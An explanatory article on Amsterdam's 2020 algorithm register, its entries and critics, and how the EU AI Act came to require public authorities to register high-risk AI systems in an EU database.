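# The Amsterdam Algorithm Register and the EU AI Act's rules on registering public-sector AI

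## What is the Amsterdam register, and how did it differ from the database the EU first proposed?

An algorithm register is a public list in which an authority describes the algorithms it uses, whether or not they count as artificial intelligence (AI). Amsterdam and Helsinki opened two of the first in September 2020. Seven months later the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law for the whole European Union that included a public database of "high-risk" AI systems. The cities described how they used algorithms, while the Commission wanted the makers of AI systems to describe their products. During the negotiations, campaigners argued that the authorities using AI should have to register as well. The final law, which the EU amended in July 2026, requires some of them to do so.

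### The launch in 2020

The two cities presented their registers on 28 September 2020 at the Next Generation Internet Policy Summit, which the Commission and the city of Amsterdam helped organise, as VentureBeat reported. Saidot, a Finnish company whose tools help public agencies explain their AI, built both registers.

Amsterdam's register began with three systems, according to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* (2020): automated parking control, a tool that analyses residents' reports about public space, and an algorithm that calculates the probability of an illegal holiday rental. Helsinki began with four chatbots and a system for managing the city library's collection. The chatbots recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking (Wray, *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*, 2020).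 Together the registers listed eight systems, when the two cities had more than thirty AI projects under way, according to DataEthics.eu's *Building Trustworthy AI in Cities With Public AI Registers*.

Ger Baron, Amsterdam's chief technology officer, told Silicon Canals that the register was not a complete overview and that the city aimed to include every algorithm it used. Linda van de Fliert, an innovation officer who worked on the register, said the city had picked the three algorithms to provide a mix, including one with a lot of published code and another that ran on an outside supplier's software.

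Dutch authorities had been under pressure to explain their algorithms that year. A court had stopped SyRI, a state system that linked records from several government bodies and searched them for people who resembled known social security fraudsters. DutchNews.nl (2020) reported that legal experts took the ruling to mean councils could keep using algorithms if they were transparent and limited in their approach. Amsterdam officials Baron and van de Fliert traced the register to the city's digital agenda from three years earlier, which had set conditions for the algorithms the city would buy. Van de Fliert said the city then wanted to be transparent itself.

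Reports from the launch show that the public first saw the register in September 2020, but some accounts give a different year. The Dutch government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (Digital Government, 2026) dates the register to 2019, probably because work on it began then. Van de Fliert placed the start of that work at the end of 2019.

### One entry, field by field

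The entry on illegal holiday rentals best shows what a register can tell a resident. The current online version, which differs from the 2020 one, is in the national Algorithm Register in Dutch, with a machine translation into English. The city last changed it in September 2025. It lists the start date as July 2022 and the status as "out of use".

The Algorithm Register's *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals* starts by explaining the algorithm's purpose in language that needs no technical training. Amsterdam allows people to let their home to tourists for at most 30 nights a year, to no more than four guests at a time, and they have to notify the city. Neighbours and rental platforms report suspected breaches. The city has too few inspectors to look into every report at once, so the algorithm estimated the risk that each newly reported home was being let illegally, and inspectors could take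 the most likely cases first.

The data field is more specific than one might expect. The city lists three sources:

- the population register, for the names and dates of birth of the registered occupants and the dates on which they moved in or out;
- the buildings register, for the floor area, the number of rooms, the floor the flat is on and whether the home is social housing, privately rented or owner-occupied;
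- its own files on illegal rentals from the past five years, including whether the person reporting was anonymous, what inspectors found and why they closed the case.

The city says the model uses a random forest regression, which averages the estimates of many decision trees. Each tree makes its estimate by sorting past cases through a series of questions about the data. A tree with too many layers fits the old cases so closely that it does badly on new ones, and the city writes that it studied how many layers the model could have before this happened. It also used a technique called SHAP to calculate which indicators pushed the estimate up or down in each case, and inspectors saw that breakdown next to the estimate. The city gives no figure for how often the model was right, even under the heading of performance.

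In a long field on human oversight, the city writes that the algorithm made no decisions and that a supervisor and an enforcement officer used desk research and a visit to establish whether a rental was illegal. The city concedes that the algorithm had a "substantial influence" on the order in which staff dealt with reports. To keep staff from trusting the algorithm too much, the city appointed someone to monitor it, wrote work instructions and had employees attend a workshop.

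The field on risks contains little detail. The city notes that a report might get more or less priority than it would have without the algorithm, and says it evaluated the model extensively in a pilot. The field doesn't cover whether errors fell more heavily on some groups than on others, although the 2020 entries, as Silicon Canals described them, did cover compliance with non-discrimination law. The fields for the considerations behind the choice and the type of impact assessment are marked "Field not filled in", though the city links to a document under a separate heading about assessments.

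In the parking entry, Algorithm Register's *Tax enforcement*, the city gives a better answer on the same form, one that a motorist can use. It explains that cars with cameras check more than 190,000 parking spaces. The main risk it identifies is that the algorithm misreads a number plate, the inspector misses the mistake, and somebody gets a fine they do not owe. That person has six weeks to object through a website that shows the photograph of the plate.

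The last field, for contact details, now lists a general mailbox for algorithms. VentureBeat found that the 2020 version named the person responsible for each algorithm, with their department and contact details, and gave residents a way to send feedback.

People who have reported a neighbour, or been reported by one, can learn from the register entry that the city ranked such reports by computer, what information it used to rank them, and where to write. But the entry is entirely the city's own account, and readers cannot check it from the entry alone.

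### A voluntary list, later a national one

Amsterdam listed its algorithms voluntarily and decided which ones to describe, when, and in how much detail. It could also leave fields blank. Baron thought publication benefited the city because it forced "a certain level of hygiene" on its code. He expected the register to interest the thousands of people in Amsterdam who work in technology, rather than everyone in the city.

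On 1 January 2025 Amsterdam merged its register into the national Algorithm Register, which Digital Government says was more efficient and cut the city's management costs. By April 2026 more than 500 Dutch government organisations had published over 1,300 algorithms there. The city's list, the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam*, still includes all three of Amsterdam's first systems. Parking control and the sorting of reports are marked as in use. The holiday-rental algorithm has been retired but kept on the list so that residents can still look it up.

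### The terms of the AI Act

Three institutions make EU law. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, each decide what changes they want, and both must then adopt the same text. They usually agree on it in trilogues, which are closed negotiations between the three institutions. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and EU Monitor's *Harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) lists it under this process, the ordinary legislative procedure.

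Most duties in the Act fall on either providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, which the 2021 proposal called a "user", uses an AI system under its own authority. A public authority can be either, according to the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A city that buys benefits software is a deployer. If it builds the software and starts using it under its own name, it is also the provider, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use.

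The strictest requirements short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as machinery or medical devices. The rest, which matter more for public authorities, are systems whose intended use is listed in Annex III. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission listed uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts. One item covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it.

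The Commission's list is much narrower than a city register's scope. On a plain reading, it covered none of Amsterdam's first three systems, so a register that followed it would have opened empty there. The list does not include sorting reports about litter. Checking parking payments is not a safety component of road traffic. The items on law enforcement deal with criminal offences, whereas the holiday-rental algorithm helped the city enforce its housing rules.

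### What the Commission proposed to register

Article 51 of the proposal required providers to register an Annex III system before putting it on the market or into service. Article 60 created a public EU database, run by the Commission, into which providers would enter the data. The proposal did not require users to register systems or enter data. The final Act does require public authorities that deploy AI to enter their own data, under the European Commission's *Article 71*.

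Providers mostly had to enter information that a market inspector would want, such as their name and contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, and whether it was still on the market. The Polish foundation Moje Państwo reproduced the last items on the list, which included the instructions for use and a copy of the provider's declaration that the system met the Act's requirements. Providers were to leave out the instructions for systems used in policing, migration and border control. They also had to name the member states where they had made the system available, but the database recorded nothing more specific about where it was used.

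The Commission had modelled the Act on EU product-safety law, in which the maker of a product is responsible for its design. For most uses in Annex III, including benefits, the provider would check its own system against the requirements, with no outside body involved, then sign the declaration, attach the CE mark and register. The database would let authorities, users and "other interested people" verify that a system complied. One entry per product is enough for that purpose, since all buyers get the same design and paperwork.

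But the Commission also wanted the database to allow closer oversight of systems that threaten fundamental rights, and one entry per product does not serve that aim well. In the same proposal, the Commission explained that whether a system is high-risk depends partly on "the specific purpose and modalities" of its use. The authority that runs the system largely decides these, but it did not have to register anything. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that investigates automated decision-making, later objected in *Ensure consistent and meaningful public transparency* (2023) that the public would not be able to find out where, by whom, in which context and for what purposes high-risk systems were being used.

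If a vendor sold the same benefits-screening system to 50 Dutch cities, it would register the system once under the 2021 proposal. The public would see a single entry with the system's name, its intended purpose and one country. Someone whose benefit had just been stopped could learn from the database that the system was for sale in the Netherlands, but not whether their own city had bought it.

If each of the 50 cities kept a register like Amsterdam's, the public would see 50 uses, which could differ. One city might use the score to decide which applications its staff read first, and another might use it to choose households for a home visit. Some cities might add data from their own files. Staff might check every score in one city and only the high scores in another. These differences may matter more to the person who lost the benefit than anything in the vendor's declaration, but the Commission's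 database had no field for them.

The database would not have shown who used bought systems, but this gap would have been smaller for systems that cities build themselves. A city that had developed its own benefits-screening software would have had to register it as the provider, and readers could have guessed from the entry that the city was also using it.

The registers had their own weakness. They would contain at most 50 entries, because a city could choose not to publish its use of the software, whereas the vendor would have been legally required to register. A city's entry also would not normally include the vendor's declaration of conformity.

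## How were city registers cited in the debate, and does their record support the case made from them?

During the negotiations over the AI Act, a Commission official, a network of cities and two academic critics cited the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers. The official and the network presented them as a model for other cities. None of the four credited the two cities with changing the Act. Only part of what the registers' admirers hoped for has happened since. Hundreds of Dutch authorities now publish their algorithms as Amsterdam did, but many systems are missing, and few entries include an assessment of how the system affects people's rights.

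### Who cited the registers

On the day it proposed the AI Act, the Commission also published a revised Coordinated Plan on AI, its strategy for making Europe competitive in the field. In the Plan, the Commission promised to help public administrations, including cities, create "AI algorithm registries" "to increase citizen trust". Ní Earcáin (2022), who worked in the Commission's unit on technologies for smart communities, quoted this passage in *Living-in.EU movement ‘Digital Transformation the European Way’*, a set of slides for a webinar on buying AI. The passage names no city, but Ní Earcáin added Amsterdam and Helsinki on the next slide as "existing examples" for work on common requirements.

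So the Commission proposed a compulsory database for providers and, on the same day, offered help to cities that chose to keep a register.

Ní Earcáin's slides also drew on Amsterdam's model contract clauses for buying AI. Contract terms can affect what goes into a register, because a city that has signed a strict confidentiality clause may be unable to publish much about software it has bought.

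Eurocities, a network of more than 200 large European cities, worked on the common requirements and had also taken part in the debate on the Act. In its 2022 article *Cities discuss regulation of AI and its many challenges*, its policy adviser Federica Bordelot asked for clearer high-risk categories and for public authorities to have a say in the requirements. The article describes the proposed EU database but mentions neither city's register.

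A year later the network published a data schema, a standard set of fields for an algorithm register. According to Eurocities' *Nine cities set standards for the transparent use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Barcelona, Bologna, the Brussels Capital Region, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Rotterdam and Sofia developed it from the Amsterdam and Helsinki examples. A city that uses the schema records an algorithm's purpose, its training data and any bias, as well as which department runs it and how staff oversee it. Wray (2023), in *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms*, did connect the schema with the AI Act, but only by saying that cities needed to prepare for new legislation.

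Meeri Haataja and Joanna Bryson defended the EU database in detail in *Reflections on the EU’s AI Act and How We Could Make it* (2022), calling it a "golden secret" of the proposal. They wanted registration to stay compulsory for high-risk AI systems and to be optional for all others. Bryson is a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin. Haataja runs Saidot, the company that built both city registers, so she had a commercial interest in more organisations documenting their AI.

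They argued that registering would be little burden for providers, who would already have written the documents to show compliance with the Act. The greater burden would be exposure to competitors and critics. In return, buyers could check that a product complied, and journalists investigating an incident could look for similar systems on the market.

The only benefits Haataja and Bryson listed for deployers came from consulting the database. They did not propose that cities register their own uses. They mentioned city registers in one sentence, noting that some public authorities had begun to publish them, as the Coordinated Plan recommended. They named no city there and cited Amsterdam only for its procurement terms. They were much firmer about enforcement, calling it "simply unacceptable" that member states could spare public authorities from fines.

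In written questions in the *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021) of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the liberal VVD raised the EU database mainly as a possible burden on small firms. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), Dekker-Abdulaziz of the D66 party instead asked the government to press for both an algorithm register and a human rights assessment in the Act itself. She expected the Netherlands to lead Europe on the register but did not mention Amsterdam.

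State secretary Van Huffelen promised to argue for the assessment. She also wanted the Act to regulate the users of algorithms as well as the makers, because one software company may supply many users. The same reasoning supports registering users, although she was speaking about regulating use in general.

These citations show that people in the debate knew of the registers. Showing that the registers influenced the Act would require an amendment or a negotiator's explanation that gives them as a reason, and none of these documents contains one. Similar fields on the forms would not establish borrowing either, because, as Das and Guha (2026) warn in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, authorities with the same administrative problem may arrive at the same fields independently.

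Amsterdam's influence in the Netherlands is better documented. Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the Dutch interior ministry, told Digital Government that the city's experience was an important inspiration for the national Algorithm Register.

### Floridi's hopes and the reply from Cath and Jansen

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, praised the registers less than a month after their launch. He thought they could help people see AI as an ordinary public utility. He also expected publicity to improve how cities behaved, because the fact that "someone may be watching is sufficient to make a positive difference" (letter quoted in Cath and Jansen, *Dutch Comfort*, 2021). He wrote that more services could easily be added to the registers.

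Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who had both done fieldwork in the Netherlands, called the registers a laudable first step but disagreed with most of the rest of the case for them. They objected mainly to what the cities had left out. The few entries did not cover welfare or law enforcement, where the danger of discrimination is greatest. Amsterdam also listed only its own systems, such as its parking cars and an experimental crowd monitor. It left out the commercial scanning vehicles that drove through the city and the facial recognition that police had tested in the same places as the crowd monitor. Someone who relied on the register would therefore have underestimated the amount of surveillance.

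Even the published list changed. Cath and Jansen noticed in 2021 that Amsterdam had removed two entries from the register's homepage, including one for a tool that monitored the 1.5-metre distance rule during the pandemic. That entry was still elsewhere on the website, but they could not tell why the city had moved it.

Cath and Jansen also objected to the timing, because a city that registers a system already in use has skipped the discussion of whether to use it at all. They called the result "ethics theater", a visible measure that gives people a sense of oversight but little actual oversight. They also doubted Floridi's point about monitoring. In practice, a few underfunded experts, campaigners and journalists do the monitoring, and in the Netherlands they had started before the register existed.

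Some of these criticisms have held up better than others. Cath and Jansen described the entries as "largely uncontentious", but that hardly fits an algorithm that ranked reports about residents' homes for inspection. They also thought cities would probably never list their most sensitive systems. Rotterdam has since listed eight algorithms it classes as high-risk and twelve low-risk ones, according to Gemeente.nu's undated article *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI*. But Rotterdam's audit office identified more than 60 models, some of them very advanced, so the worry about omissions was justified even in a city that was trying to list its algorithms.

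Floridi may have been right about behaviour, though for a different reason. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) summarises a 2024 study of the Dutch register in which Nieuwenhuizen found that registering an algorithm makes civil servants consider whether it is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage the risks. She called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". The benefit comes from filling in the form, so it may occur even if no resident reads the entry.

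### How many systems are missing

For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 national government organisations which AI systems they were using or had tried in the past five years. They reported 433, of which only 22 (5%) were in the Algorithm Register.

The 5% figure is a share of all the AI systems reported. In the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025), a written exchange with the government, senators from GroenLinks-PvdA mistakenly presented it as the share of high-risk systems. The organisations rated 30 systems as high-risk. Based on the 5% figure alone, anywhere from none to 22 of those 30 could have been registered.

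The figure also understates the register's coverage of systems in use. Of the 433 systems, 167 were experiments still under way, 141 had ended and 120 were in use. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the register covered at most 18% of them and omitted at least 98. The Algemene Rekenkamer relied on what the organisations reported and did not check whether their answers were complete.

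Some of the missing systems did not belong in the register. The government told the Tweede Kamer that an experiment with no effect on the public, for example, need not be registered. It also said that finding, assessing and registering systems takes time and staff. All ministries promised to register at least their high-risk systems by the end of 2025.

Other counts from around the same time found large gaps. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Onderzoeksplan algoritmes* (2025), a research plan by that city's audit office, cites a 2024 Open State Foundation study, which found that Dutch government gave some insight into only 2% of its algorithmic decision-making and that the entries were often incomplete and unclear. Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

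By April 2026 the register had grown to over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 organisations, and the interior ministry was aiming for 1,600 that year. Das and Guha, who searched for registers that summer, worked with 1,507 Dutch records. Many authorities can evidently do what Amsterdam did, which was far from obvious in 2020. But the April totals average fewer than three algorithms per organisation, while auditors found more than 60 models in Rotterdam alone. The April totals also can't be compared with the 5% figure, because the register includes simpler algorithms that do not count as AI.

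Das and Guha also looked for gaps by comparing the Dutch national register with the Dutch entries in Public Sector Tech Watch, a separate collection that covers several countries. They could match only nine of the 168 systems there to the register. They caution that names and definitions differ between the two lists, so they will have missed some matches. Even so, a reader who wants to know what Dutch authorities use would do well to check both.

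### What the entries contain

Peljto and colleagues assessed the quality of two German platforms against a proposal for a German national register, which Lorenz wrote and AlgorithmWatch published in 2025. They turned the proposal's goals into checklists and marked each item as met, partly met, not met or impossible to judge from outside.

One platform, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten, covers the federal administration. Participation is voluntary, and by May 2026 the platform described 115 active systems. It covered basic facts reasonably well, such as what a system is for and who runs it, but covered risk poorly. The fields for the data protection impact assessment were empty for every system the researchers analysed. The other platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme, published no risk information. Neither offered the public a forum for questions or concerns.

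The second platform tells us less about city registers, because it mainly presents AI from research and industry. The scoring is also crude, as the authors acknowledge: a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. The empty fields are the stronger evidence, since nobody needs a scoring system to see them. Nieuwenhuizen found much the same in the Netherlands, where only 5% of register entries included a fundamental rights assessment. (This has nothing to do with the Court of Audit's 5%.)

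The global study is much larger. Das and Guha gathered 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorted what the registers asked for into 23 fields. They left out registers run by individual cities, so their results bear on the general idea rather than on Amsterdam's own list. Every register gave a system's name and the organisation responsible, and most included a description. Hardly any asked for the facts someone would need to challenge a decision:

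- only the United States had a field for how to appeal;
- only the Netherlands and the United States asked about risks;
- only France and the Netherlands asked for the legal basis.

A longer form did not guarantee more information. The American inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies had filled in only 55% of them on average. Argentina's had five fields, all complete, which shows that a register can score perfectly for completeness while requiring little information.

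The Eurocities schema compares well with these forms. Peljto and colleagues note that it has a required field for training data, separate from the data the system uses day to day, and that it covers how people can object. The Dutch national standard has no separate field for training data. But cities use the Eurocities schema voluntarily, so "required" means only that a city ought to fill the field in.

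### A legal duty, or a different remedy

Many of these gaps are to be expected in a voluntary list, because authorities that don't have to register leave systems out, publish late and skip the awkward fields. A law could specify who must register, require an entry before a system goes into use and make the risk fields compulsory. On this reading, the cities showed that registers were workable, but experience since then has shown that goodwill is not enough. This is the more persuasive reading for missing entries, which are the best-documented failing.

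There is little direct evidence of what a legal duty would achieve. A 2024 comparison of five jurisdictions by Leslie and Selman, which Peljto and colleagues cite, found that no country had comprehensive, legally enforceable disclosure standards. The United Kingdom comes closest to a test, having made its recording standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Two years later, Das and Guha found almost every available field filled in, compared with about 84% for most Dutch records. But the British register had only 133 records, less than a tenth of the Dutch total. The comparison is rough because the registers differ in what they cover, but it suggests that a mandate may do more to make records complete than to increase their number.

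The wording of a registration duty can also affect which systems are registered. The Algemene Rekenkamer pointed out that organisations have an incentive not to class a system as high-risk, because that lets them avoid the Act's strict requirements. If registration depends on the same classification, an authority that wants to keep a system off the register has another reason to choose a lower class.

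Other weaknesses would remain under any duty to register, and these are the reasons to doubt registers themselves. Authorities would still write their own entries. The Dutch government told the Eerste Kamer that the interior ministry checks entries before publication, but the ministry cannot tell from an entry whether the algorithm treats people fairly. Supervisory bodies and watchdog groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the published information was of limited use to them. She concluded that registers should be written for these expert readers if the aim is to hold authorities to account from outside. That would mean including more technical detail than most residents want.

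A register also cannot settle whether a city should use AI for a task at all, the question Cath and Jansen cared about most. Kewal, whose ministry runs the national register, partly agrees. She told Digital Government that registration is "just the starting point" for a discussion that should include whether to stop using some algorithms.

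## What did AlgorithmWatch, EDRi and their allies demand, and what did the legislators accept?

Campaigners wanted every organisation that used a high-risk AI system to register that use in the EU database. They later asked public authorities to register all the AI they used, whatever its risk. The legislators required public authorities to register high-risk systems, but they put entries on policing and migration where the public cannot see them. Parliament's lead negotiators and the Council had accepted the basic duty by the end of 2022, so most of the later argument was about its limits.

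### The 2021 statement

On 30 November 2021, seven months after the Commission's proposal, a coalition published *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, drafted it with AlgorithmWatch and eight other organisations. One early copy lists 114 signatories, EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) lists EDRi and 119 others, and AlgorithmWatch later put the total at 123.

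The signatories called the EU database "a promising opportunity" but objected that only providers would fill it in. They wanted deployers to register each high-risk system before using it. Each entry would list the provider, the deployer, the system's purpose and context, and the people affected. It would also include the results of a fundamental rights impact assessment, in which the deployer describes in writing, before using the system, how it may affect people's rights.

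They also wanted deployers to notify people affected by a high-risk system and give them a link to its database entry. Someone whose benefit had been stopped could then find the entry without knowing that the database existed or which product to search for.

The Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, a network that Amsterdam founded with Barcelona and New York in 2018, is on EDRi's list of signatories. This is the closest link between Amsterdam and the campaign, but it is weak. The signatories did not mention any city register, and EDRi described the statement as a baseline they agreed on, so the coalition's signature doesn't show that Amsterdam pressed for this particular demand.

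### The argument from use

The signatories accepted that some risks come from how AI systems are designed, but argued that "significant risks stem from how they are used". A provider checks its system before selling it, and cannot know at that point everything buyers will do with it. Deployers therefore have to assess their own use, and the public needs to know about that use as well as the product.

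In April 2023, AlgorithmWatch also argued that a public record would give outsiders a chance to check providers and deployers, since the Act relies largely on them to assess themselves. It called such a record a necessary but not sufficient step towards responsible use.

AlgorithmWatch introduced its demand that the Act take account of context with the example of an Austrian employment agency that planned to score unemployed people on their employability. The program turned out to discriminate against women and people with disabilities. The example only partly supports the argument that risk depends on use, because a program that gives women lower scores for being women is badly designed wherever it is used. But the effect on a jobseeker also depends on whether the agency gives people with low scores more help or less, which the deployer knows best.

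The same argument applies to private companies, since an employer can misuse a recruitment tool just as a city can misuse benefits software. AlgorithmWatch gave further reasons to ask more of public authorities: they hold sensitive personal data, make decisions with serious consequences for individuals, and have a primary duty to protect fundamental rights.

### The amendments of April 2023

In April 2023, two months before Parliament's vote, AlgorithmWatch set out its demands in a paper as draft legal text. EDRi, Access Now, the European Disability Forum and the Panoptykon Foundation supported the paper.

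Its first amendment would have required all deployers, public and private, to register their high-risk systems before using them and to file a new entry for each use. If 50 cities had bought the same benefits-screening system, each would have filed its own entry, and a city using the system for two purposes would have filed two.

Public authorities would also have had to register every other AI system they used, "regardless of their level of risk". *Draft AI Act*, AlgorithmWatch's 2021 submission on the proposal, had already called for a list of all automated decision-making systems used by public authorities. The joint statement that November covered only high-risk deployments.

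This demand came closest to what Amsterdam was already doing. It would have covered the holiday-rental algorithm, which fell outside Annex III, but not the simpler, non-AI algorithms that a city register can include.

AlgorithmWatch also wanted the database to cover some other systems, even when a private company used them and the Act did not class them as high-risk. These included emotion recognition, biometric categorisation (which sorts people into groups by physical or behavioural traits), and systems that evaluate people and influence their access to goods and services. Both the provider and the deployer would have had to register.

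Each deployer's entry would have linked to the provider's entry, where there was one, and described:

- the purpose of the use and its context, including where and for how long the deployer would use the system;
- the system's general logic, its main design choices and what it was built to optimise;
- the people it would foreseeably affect;
- the results of the impact assessment.

If privacy law prevented a deployer from publishing the full results of an assessment of a high-risk system, the deployer would have to give them to the national supervisor and name that supervisor in the database. For an ordinary low-risk system, an authority would publish an assessment only if it had already carried one out.

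The amendments would have closed the gap in the 2021 proposal, but their requirements for public authorities were very broad. AlgorithmWatch set no minimum level of importance, so a town hall might have had to register its spam filter. The form for such systems had eleven fields, including one for an assessment of the system's environmental impact over its lifetime.

Some deployers would also have struggled to explain a system's logic. AlgorithmWatch proposed that they ask the provider, and providers of high-risk systems would have had to publish a basic explanation anyway. But the amendments did not require providers of low-risk systems to answer, so a small town could have been legally required to publish an explanation that its provider refused to give.

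### Parliament and the Council accept a duty in 2022

A narrower duty was already in Parliament's draft a year before AlgorithmWatch published its amendments. In April 2022, Benifei and Tudorache (2022), the two members leading Parliament's work, proposed in their *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* that "users who are public authorities or Union institutions, bodies, offices or agencies" register before using a high-risk system. The duty also covered anyone using such a system on their behalf, and the registration article made no exception for police or border authorities.

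The draft came five months after the joint statement, so the campaign may have influenced it. Benifei and Tudorache explained some of their amendments in writing, but not this one.

In *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations*, AlgorithmWatch welcomed the draft's registration by public authorities and its promise of a database that was easy to navigate and machine-readable. It objected that the database would leave out private deployers and that authorities would register only their high-risk uses.

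The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. Its committee of national ambassadors had summarised the text for ministers in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2022). According to this summary, "certain users" that were "public authorities, agencies or bodies" would have to register. The Council exempted law enforcement, border control, immigration and asylum authorities.

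The Council made two other changes that would have reduced what the remaining authorities had to register. It removed three uses from Annex III, including crime analytics and checks on whether travel documents were genuine. For the uses still on the list, a system would not be high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision, so authorities would not have to register it.

### Parliament's position in June 2023

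Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the vote. In the official text, which the European Parliament (2024) published the following January, two groups had to "register the use" of a high-risk system:

- "deployers who are public authorities or Union institutions, bodies, offices or agencies", and deployers acting on their behalf;
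- companies "designated as a gatekeeper", meaning the largest online platforms under EU competition rules.

Other deployers could register voluntarily. Within the private sector, Parliament therefore accepted the campaigners' demand for mandatory registration only for a few very large companies. It did not accept the demand that authorities register AI of every risk level. But its registration article, like the 2022 draft, had no exemption for policing or migration.

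AlgorithmWatch wanted the database to contain "structured digital data based on a standardised protocol". Parliament adopted exactly those words, which were not in the draft report's article on the database. This suggests that the campaigners and Parliament were working from the same text. Parliament may have taken the wording from the campaigners, or AlgorithmWatch may have taken it from a draft already circulating among members. Either way, the match is firmer evidence of a link to the drafting than anyone has produced for the city registers.

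In July 2023, as the campaigners prepared for the trilogues, 150 organisations signed *EU Trilogues* (2023), which EDRi and AlgorithmWatch drafted with 11 others. The signatories wanted all deployers to register their use of high-risk systems and of any system used "in the public sphere". They also asked for an outright ban on emotion recognition. They did not repeat the detailed list of fields or the demand to register further private systems.

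They were now concerned about what the Council had removed. They opposed "any exemption to the obligation to register" high-risk uses in law enforcement and migration, and any extra test that would let AI developers decide whether their own systems were risky enough to regulate.

### Secrecy in policing and border control

In 2022 the Council justified its changes for law enforcement by the need to protect "sensitive operational data". A year later, before the last trilogue, its Spanish presidency sent member states a note asking how far they would compromise. In the note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2023), the presidency wanted to keep almost all the exceptions because police "must be able to continue to use artificial intelligence in their vital work".

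The presidency gave this reason for a group of exceptions, including some on human oversight, and did not explain how a public entry would hinder the police. The need for secrecy justifies withholding some fields more than others. If a police force published where and when it used a surveillance system, as AlgorithmWatch wanted, people could avoid the system. Knowing only that the force had bought it would help them much less. The Commission had made a similar distinction in 2021, when it withheld the instructions for use of police and border systems but left the rest of the provider's entry public.

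The campaigners thought the public most needed information in these areas. In *EU Trilogues* they argued that state surveillance disproportionately targets people who are already marginalised and undermines their legal rights. Cath and Jansen had similarly complained that Amsterdam's register left out police facial recognition.

The presidency proposed as a compromise that law enforcement authorities register their AI systems, but "in a secure non-public database with limited amount of information". This went further than the Council's 2022 position, which exempted them from registration. The people subject to these systems still would not know about them, though supervisors would.

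### The cost of the new duties

The argument about administrative burden was mainly about impact assessments. In *The European Parliament's AI Regulation*, Haataja and Bryson (2023) examined the version that Parliament's committees had adopted in May. They had defended the EU database a year earlier, but now thought Parliament was asking too much of deployers.

Haataja and Bryson's main example was recruitment. An employer using AI to choose between applicants would have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, while an employer whose overworked staff made the choice would not, although people can be just as biased. They thought this made no sense. They also considered it "clearly overly demanding" to require a consultation for every deployment, and warned that heavy duties would tempt organisations to claim that their software was not "intelligent".

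They did not discuss deployers' duty to register their uses. They welcomed Parliament's plan to have the makers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) register their documentation in the EU database. Their objection about cost is relevant to deployers' entries only because the campaigners wanted those entries to include the results of an impact assessment.

Haataja and Bryson agreed with the campaigners on one point, the test Parliament had added to Annex III. Under this test, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk of harm". They called the process "extremely problematic", partly because it gave wide discretion to providers who preferred not to comply.

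The Council had not included an impact assessment in its position. Its presidency now told member states that some form of assessment was "absolutely necessary" for a deal with Parliament, but proposed a version that would be "relatively light and easy to comply with". Only public bodies and private companies providing services of general interest would have to do one, and they could skip whatever they had already covered in a data protection assessment. Public bodies might only have to notify a supervisor of the results, instead of holding a six-week consultation.

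### The December 2023 deal

The presidency's note also shows that little of the registration duty was still in dispute. Negotiators had provisionally agreed the registration article by early October, subject to final checks. It returned to the agenda in December only as part of the discussion of law enforcement exceptions.

The legislators reached a deal on the whole Act on 8 December 2023. In the final text, the duty to register applies to "deployers that are public authorities", to EU institutions and to those acting for either. The text omits Parliament's requirement for gatekeepers. Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a "secure non-public section" of the database.

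The negotiators also kept an extra test for high-risk systems. Under the compromise described in an earlier note from the Council of the European Union, systems listed in Annex III would be high-risk by default, but a provider could conclude that its own system was an exception. This became the Article 6(3) exemption, which the campaigners had opposed. The 2024 text still required a provider that relied on the exemption to register the system.

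The campaigners won more on who must register than on what an entry contains. A public authority must identify itself, link to the provider's entry and summarise any impact assessment the law requires. The entry has no separate field for the context of use, although the campaigners wanted deployers to register mainly to disclose that context. If 50 cities bought the same benefits software, the public could now find out which cities had bought it, but would have to rely on each city's assessment summary to learn how it was used.

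The table compares the demands with the Act as adopted in 2024, before the 2026 amendments.

| Demand | The Act as adopted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public authorities register high-risk uses | They must do so before use. Critical infrastructure is the exception, with registration at national level. | Accepted |
| Private deployers register high-risk uses | They may register voluntarily, unless they act for a public authority. | Refused |
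| Public authorities register all AI, whatever its risk | The duty covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. | Refused |
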